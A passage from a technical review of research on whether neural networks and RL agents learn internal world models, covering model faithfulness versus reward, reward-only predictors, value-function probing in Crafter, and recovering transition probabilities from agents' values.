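The orbit networks also have no actions to choose. A planet circling its sun resembles an exosystem, and a network that can continue any such orbit resembles an internal model of one. Newtonian and Keplerian networks would make different predictions if something knocked the planet onto a new path. The Newtonian network could soon predict the new path from the last two positions, while the Keplerian network would still be fitting its ellipse to points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that has learned the mechanism would generalize to such unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

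### Success with an inaccurate model

Researchers build some agents around an explicit world model. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two networks trained to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the state of the game from the networks' activations, and interventions showed that the networks use this information. These findings do not establish whether the networks predict the game accurately over several steps.

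Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if its states keep matching the environment's after every action and no two environment states share a model state. Baltieri and colleagues' definition of a model includes the first condition but not the second.

Three world-model designs, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, learned to control a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran each world model forward without new observations and compared its states with those it reached when given the actual observations. High reward did not imply close agreement. In the cart task, a version of TD-MPC2 that received a single image and the true velocities had a reward of 865, close to the 878 of a version that received the full state, but its agreement after 30 steps was only 5%. LeWM with the same kind of input reached 94% agreement but a reward of only 195.

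TD-MPC2 also has networks that choose actions and estimate future reward, and these may hold knowledge that its explicit model lacks. Its success therefore shows only that accurate information about the cart need not be in the component called the "world model", not that the controller can do without that information. Accurate prediction is also not always enough for control, as LeWM's low reward illustrates. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives a general reason. A model that learns only from observed events can learn which events occur together without learning what would have happened under a different action.

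### Predicting only the reward

An agent with one purpose may not need to predict its environment. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that write many versions of a program and must decide which to run, because one run can take hours. Some agents ask a language model to predict how each program would behave, then choose based on the predictions. Lee and colleagues prove that no such method can beat the best possible rule for choosing directly from the same information, because the predictions are computed from that information and add nothing new about which program will perform best.

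They also construct a case in which predicting more makes the choice worse. Running a program produces a log with one digit for success or failure and ten digits about progress. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%, but a progress digit is 1 only 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. Suppose the predictor has to describe all eleven digits of a program's log with a single rate. The best-fitting rates are

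A: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 ≈ 0.16

B: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 ≈ 0.85

so it chooses B every time. A predictor that fitted only the success digit would choose A. The example depends on a predictor too crude to treat the digits separately, but large networks also have limited capacity, and most of what they could predict about the world is irrelevant to any given choice.

Lee and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 pairs of programs to predict which program in each pair would score higher. It was right on 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, and on 71.5% of those in which neither program had appeared in its training data. General-purpose language models scored between 53% and 62%. The specialised model had the advantage of learning from real runs of the same 26 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that a world model trained on those runs would do worse. The theorem also compares rules with equal information,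 not networks of equal size, and Lee and colleagues accept that reasoning through an outcome can help a limited network get closer to the best choice.

Their model can be used to answer only one question. If the agent also needed to predict which program would use less memory, the model would need new training, whereas an accurate prediction of the whole run would answer both questions. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained sequence models to reconstruct Othello boards. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true boards, and the original training had required only that the legal moves be right.

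Predicting reward can involve rules of the environment. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. One of its networks estimates how much reward is still to come. In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues edited scenes to add or remove each item. The estimate was highest with both present in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random ordering. They conclude that the network has a world model. The results may show only that it has learned which combinations lead to reward, since the study didn't test whether it could predict what the scene would look like afterwards. The researchers also edited the network's inputs rather than its activations, so the experiment doesn't show how the network represents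 the rule.

An agent's estimates of reward can reveal more about its environment when it has more goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard equation for the value of an action, which is the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that for some goal a cold room is worth 0, a comfortable one 10 and a hot one 5, and that the agent values turning on the heater at 7. The heater might make the room comfortable 70% of the time and leave it cold otherwise, or it might leave it cold 20% of the time, make it comfortable 60% and make it hot 20%. A second goal, for which a hot room is worth 10 and the others nothing, distinguishes these cases, because the heater's value for that goal is 0 in the first and 2 in the second.

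Each goal supplies one such equation, and Letcher and colleagues prove that enough different goals determine every transition probability. If each action has only one possible outcome, a single goal can be enough, as long as no two states have the same value. In simulated grids of four connected rooms, they recovered nearly perfect models from one goal when moves were reliable, four when wind disturbed them, and twenty when the agent sometimes jumped to a random place. They also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a jointed arm to four positions. New policies trained only in that model could bring the arm to chosen speeds almost as well as possible, although none of the original agent's goals involved speed.

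The agent's values therefore contained information that its training had never required it to use in this way. But Letcher and colleagues had to extract the model and train new policies in it, so their experiment doesn't show that the original agent could have used the information on its own.

### What a system's abilities reveal

The internal model principle is of little help in finding world models in systems like these. Suppose a controller balances a pole on a cart in a steady wind and removes the wind's effect exactly and robustly. Under the assumptions of the linear theorem, the controller must contain an integrator, but the integrator holds no information about how the pole would fall if the cart stopped. The Sokoban agent has no steady disturbance to remove, so the principle doesn't imply that it contains any model, yet it is much more plausible that this agent has a world model.

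A high score on one task doesn't show that an agent has an accurate model of its environment, since an inaccurate model or a good estimate of reward can be enough. Success at many different goals is better evidence, because an agent can lack fewer facts about the environment and still succeed. A language agent that can handle many kinds of work on a computer probably has a good deal of information about what its commands do. The recovery theorems reach a stronger conclusion, but they need a guarantee over specific families of goals that ordinary benchmarks don't test. The agent may also lack information that no task required.

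Failing to find a model is weak evidence that there isn't one. A probe tests for one variable in one form, and as Liu and colleagues point out, researchers have to know in advance what to look for. Someone who probed the Keplerian network only for forces would have found an imperfect Newtonian model and missed the ellipse.

The most informative experiments use situations where a system with the model would act differently from one without it. Researchers could ask an agent that runs the heating to plan for a night with the window open, a combination missing from its training, and check whether the plan allows for the extra heat loss. They could then close the window, change the activations that a probe decodes as "window shut", and see whether the agent returns to the earlier plan. In Sokoban, researchers could guess the relevant variables from the rules of the game, but nobody has a complete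 list for an agent that works with people, software and the internet.
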